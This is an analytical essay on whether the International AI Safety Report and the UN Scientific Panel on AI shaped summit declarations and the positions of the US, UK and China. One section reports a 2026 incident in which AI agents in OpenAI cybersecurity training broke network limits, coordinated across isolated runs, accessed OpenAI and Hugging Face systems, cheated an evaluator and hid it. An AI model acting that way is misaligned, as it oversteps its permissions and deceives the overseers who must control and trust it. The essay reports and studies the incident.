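The full first edition of the report, which 30 countries had helped to produce, came out in time for the Paris summit of February 2025. At the summit, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed a statement that doesn't mention the report (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories did praise the Bletchley summit, where the report began, and supported a UN scientific panel that did not yet exist.

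The next summit's text, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi (February 18* (2026), leaves out the report too. Comparing the three texts shows how the subject changed:

| Summit text | Times "risk" appears | Mentions the Safety Report | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 18 | It did not exist yet | Signed | Signed | Signed |
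| Paris, 2025 | 1 | No | Refused | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | No | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The single mention in Paris concerns risks to the integrity of information. The New Delhi text also omits the word "safety". So in the years when governments received their first full scientific assessments of AI's dangers, their joint statements stopped discussing those dangers. The governments may still have believed in them. Each host sets the agenda, and France and India were more interested in access and investment than Britain had been. But if the report was meant to keep safety on the summits' agenda, it failed.

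The American position did change between Bletchley and Paris, but it moved in the opposite direction to the report. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris wanted to address the full range of AI's risks, including "threats to humanity as a whole". In Paris her successor, JD Vance, began with "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". Bommasani quotes the two speeches together to show how closely the summits depend on politics. The United States gave no formal reasons for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette, but Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The election between the two speeches explains the change much better than any briefing could.

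Britain's refusal is harder to interpret. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports the government's complaint that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Taken literally, the complaint means Britain thought the statement wasn't serious enough about the dangers, which is close to the reasoning in the Safety Report. But Britain had commissioned the report and had held this view since 2023, so it didn't learn it from the report.

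Britain may also have refused to sign the statement to stay on good terms with the Trump administration, which had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium. A British trade body welcomed the refusal partly because it would help companies work with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. An expert at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found it difficult to tell what in the statement the government objected to.

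The New Delhi summit tests the two explanations. If Britain had refused the Paris statement because it was too weak on national security, it should have objected at least as much to the New Delhi text, which never mentions risk. Britain signed that text, and so did the United States. This fits the explanation that Britain followed its ally, but it doesn't prove it, because the New Delhi text has a short passage on the security of AI systems and proposes so little on global governance that less of it could be unclear.

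The second edition of the Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) promised that the report's findings would inform the discussions in India. One week later, EU officials circulated a revised draft of the summit declaration to member states (Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026)). The final text differs from that draft only in corrections to grammar and punctuation and in the names of those who endorsed it. Nothing ministers heard about AI's capabilities in New Delhi changed the declaration's wording beyond these details.

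The report's late publication is only a partial excuse, because negotiators who wanted the findings could have found them earlier. The nominees on its advisory panel had seen earlier drafts, and Bengio's team had published two updates in the autumn.

The US signature isn't a sign of persuasion either. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls it noteworthy after the US refusal in Paris. But during the summit Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to the Oman Observer. He could sign without contradicting himself because the declaration requires so little, and the word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. India also delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures, and TIME described the summit as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting.

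The summit texts support none of the three verdicts for either edition. But joint statements are a narrow test, because a ministry may have used the report to write its own country's rules without asking other states to mention it.

### How the UN got its scientific panel

The UN Scientific Panel owes its existence to another group of experts. In October 2023 the Secretary-General set up an advisory body on AI with some 38 members, and on 25 March 2024 it presented its ideas to governments. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, describes the presentation and the American reply. Several of the proposals led to something:

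| Proposal, March 2024 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel on AI that reports every six months | The UN Scientific Panel, which reports every year and publishes short briefs in between |
| A high-level group that meets every year to discuss AI governance | The Global Dialogue, open to all member states |
| A small AI office in the UN secretariat | A broader office for digital technologies, which coordinates the Panel's secretariat |
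| A global fund with $10 billion to start | $100 million in the April 2024 draft of the Global Digital Compact |

The Global Digital Compact is a UN agreement on digital technology. The advisers made their presentation while diplomats were still drafting it, about half a year before leaders were due to adopt it. By late April the draft included a scientific panel. This timing gave the advisers a chance to influence the draft, but it doesn't prove that they caused the panel to be included. At the AI summits, by contrast, the main briefings came out when the texts were nearly finished.

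"Reasoning adopted" seems a fair verdict for the UN's members as a group, since they created two bodies much like the ones the experts had described. But there are two reasons to be careful. First, the experts were not outsiders. The Secretary-General had appointed them, and diplomats believed their views matched those of the UN's leadership. Second, the proposals were about institutions, and a government could support a scientific panel without changing its mind about what AI can do.

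Many governments also had their own reasons. China said at the talks in April 2024 that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Every country has a seat at the UN, unlike at a summit. In Paris, 58 countries repeated their commitment to the panel and the dialogue six months before the General Assembly created both by consensus.

The United States had opposed the idea. In a confidential paper it gave other governments in April 2024, it called proposals for new UN panels and funds "premature". It argued that a scientific panel might struggle to reach consensus on technical questions and could be "potentially counterproductive". It wanted to strengthen existing bodies instead, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO.

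The resolution passed without a vote in August 2025. This doesn't show that the United States had come to support it, since a consensus means only that no state insisted on voting. The United States then voted against the Panel's members in February 2026. Between the American paper and that vote, Biden's cautious opposition to new UN bodies had given way to Trump's much broader opposition to global governance. After Trump's speech to the UN in September 2025, less than a month after the resolution, Bommasani thought the Panel might be in jeopardy. "Position changed" therefore doesn't fit the United States.

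American objections may nevertheless have influenced the Panel's design, since staff from the ITU and UNESCO now work in its secretariat. But both agencies had been defending their own roles, arguing that they already did what the UN's technology envoy was proposing, so their objections may explain the staffing instead.

### The July report and the Global Dialogue

The Panel's first report makes no recommendations, which makes its influence harder to detect. Journalists at the launch on 1 July 2026 repeatedly asked about the lack of recommendations, and one asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, answered that a report without policy advice is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to the United Nations transcript.

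A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that the climate panel had spent its early years explaining the science, and "it didn't work". Bengio replied that facts get distorted when scientists mix them with preferences, citing the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries. His answer is a good defence of the report's credibility, but it doesn't address the reporter's worry that governments can accept every fact and do nothing. The Secretary-General, who is free to give advice, told governments at the same event, "do not wait".

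Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that the report gives decision makers a shared scientific language, as UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports. In the terms used here, he was hoping for "wording adopted". Some of the report's language would be easier to trace than the rest:

- On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. A delegate who quotes both scores and the period has probably read the report or an article about it.
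- The United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters and China has 15%. These figures are also specific, but the Panel took them from existing estimates.
- Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because they need evidence to act and the evidence arrives late. Bengio presented this as an existing term, so it would be a poor marker.

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Global Dialogue as "informed by" the report. The Dialogue was meant to draw on the report, so this description isn't evidence that any government learned something from it. Chatham House's account of the Dialogue looks like more promising evidence, because it discusses the gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else, and the Panel had warned of the same gap.

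But governments were already worried about the gap. Bengio told the launch event that General Assembly members asked him and Ressa many questions about the concentration of power and the divide between countries when they met on 19 June. The co-chairs may have prompted some of those questions, but governments had already put access to AI first on their list of priorities in the Paris statement of February 2025, a year before the Panel had any members. A delegate who raised the gap in Geneva was most likely repeating a national position.

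A less familiar request would be better evidence. Ressa suggested at the launch that official statisticians and independent evaluators get privacy-protected access to data on how people use AI, so that they could measure its economic effects instead of guessing. If a government with no earlier interest in this asked for it in Geneva, "reasoning adopted" would be plausible. "Position changed" would require more evidence, such as a new instruction from the capital. Five days is very little time for a ministry to read the report, agree on a new position and rewrite a minister's speech.

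The report is more likely to influence the next Dialogue, in May 2027. Researchers still have time to record governments' positions before the Panel publishes its second report.

### The September brief and the incident behind it

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed limits on their network access, communicated between runs OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and gained access to parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a republished UN News story.

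The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this the subject of its first thematic brief, which it introduces in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief draws on both companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. It concludes that more capable agents can be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do, and that stopping the agents in this case doesn't show that people could stop stronger ones. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

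The brief also makes no recommendations. It describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with dangerous failures, and leaves the choice to governments. But UN News reported that the Panel "called" for AI safeguards to be adapted. The mistake is understandable, because one member, Qinghua Lu, says in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards". A diplomat who read only the news story would wrongly believe that the Panel as a whole had called for this.

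The Panel timed the brief's release for the week world leaders met in New York, and two days later the Security Council discussed the safety of advanced AI. Speakers talked about agents that escape control, but the brief may not have been the reason. The incident had been public since July, and Council members had already discussed AI privately on 2 September. France, which presided over the Council, must have planned the meeting and invited its four witnesses before the brief came out. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister revealed another breach by an OpenAI agent.

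Separating the brief's effect from the incident's requires looking for ideas that were in the brief but not in the earlier disclosures. The obvious candidate is Bengio's explanation that three conditions had come together: an agent with the wrong goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. But he said researchers had "long warned" about these conditions, so a speaker could have learned of them elsewhere.

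A better candidate is the suggestion, in the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Security Council's responsibility. In 2023 Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at all. If a state dropped this objection and cited the Panel's argument as its reason, that would be strong evidence of influence.

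The best-known statements from the meeting fail this test. France's foreign minister wanted people's ability to control AI to keep pace with its capabilities, and the Panel had written that safeguards were not keeping pace. But the Panel had said much the same in July, and Amodei made a similar point at the meeting. Britain asked companies to be more transparent, a request it had already got into the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. The comparison is harder still because Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, spoke first, so a minister who repeated his argument might have heard it there ten minutes earlier.

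For these reasons, the incident explains better than the brief why so many speakers talked about loss of control. It was also more persuasive than a forecast, because even a government that distrusts Bengio or the UN could see that one company's agents had broken into another company's systems and that both companies had confirmed it. The brief may have mattered most to governments without technical staff, which had read alarming news stories for two months and could now check them against an assessment by 40 experts. Any resulting change in their beliefs or confidence would not necessarily show up in a speech.

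### Washington and Beijing in the autumn

President Trump's remarks about AI changed soon after the brief, though the brief may not have caused the change. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). The brief came out on 21 September. On 29 September the president and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

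The brief came eight days before the agreement, so it could have had an effect, but the timing doesn't show that it did. An agreement between the White House and several competing companies probably took longer than eight days to negotiate. Trump's government also seems unlikely to have taken its policy from the Panel, since it had voted against the Panel's members, and Kratsios told the Security Council two days after the brief that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

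Other influences on the president were more direct. The incidents of the summer involved American companies, whose chiefs could speak to the White House directly and may have preferred voluntary commitments to a law. The US government also gets its own technical briefings from intelligence agencies and the companies, and outsiders can't read most of them. One of those briefings may have changed the president's mind even if the UN's did not. Showing this would require a record of who briefed him between 14 and 29 September and what they told him, or an account from someone who was there.

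It is also unclear how much changed. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). That opposition is consistent with what Vance said in Paris and Kratsios said in New Delhi. The president's tone and his policy towards American companies had changed, but the country's position on international rules hardly had.

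The accord's name could mislead researchers who search speeches for new wording. On the day of the signing, an executive order directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). American officials will therefore use the term far more often from October onwards. A researcher who counted it could easily conclude that Washington had suddenly accepted the warnings about machines cleverer than people, when officials may only be referring to ordinary AI, such as a chatbot for tax forms.

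The change in Beijing came in November, when Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on this kind of risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

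The essay's passage about escaping constraints resembles the September brief, which could plausibly have influenced it, since two of the Panel's 40 members are Chinese. But the passage resembles the companies' own disclosures just as closely. It could have been based on news reports, and a journal of the Chinese Communist Party has an obvious interest in failures at American companies. Identifying the source would require a citation, a phrase that appears only in the brief, or an interview with someone who worked on the essay.

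The idea that AI could be catastrophic was also less new to Beijing than the essay's reception suggests. China had signed the warning of "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley three years before, and had wanted the UN to lead on AI since at least April 2024. An essay in a party journal shows what Chinese officials may now say in public, but it isn't a negotiating position. If China comes to the Global Dialogue in May 2027 and accepts a limit or inspection it used to refuse, its position will have changed, and the Panel's brief will be one of several possible causes.
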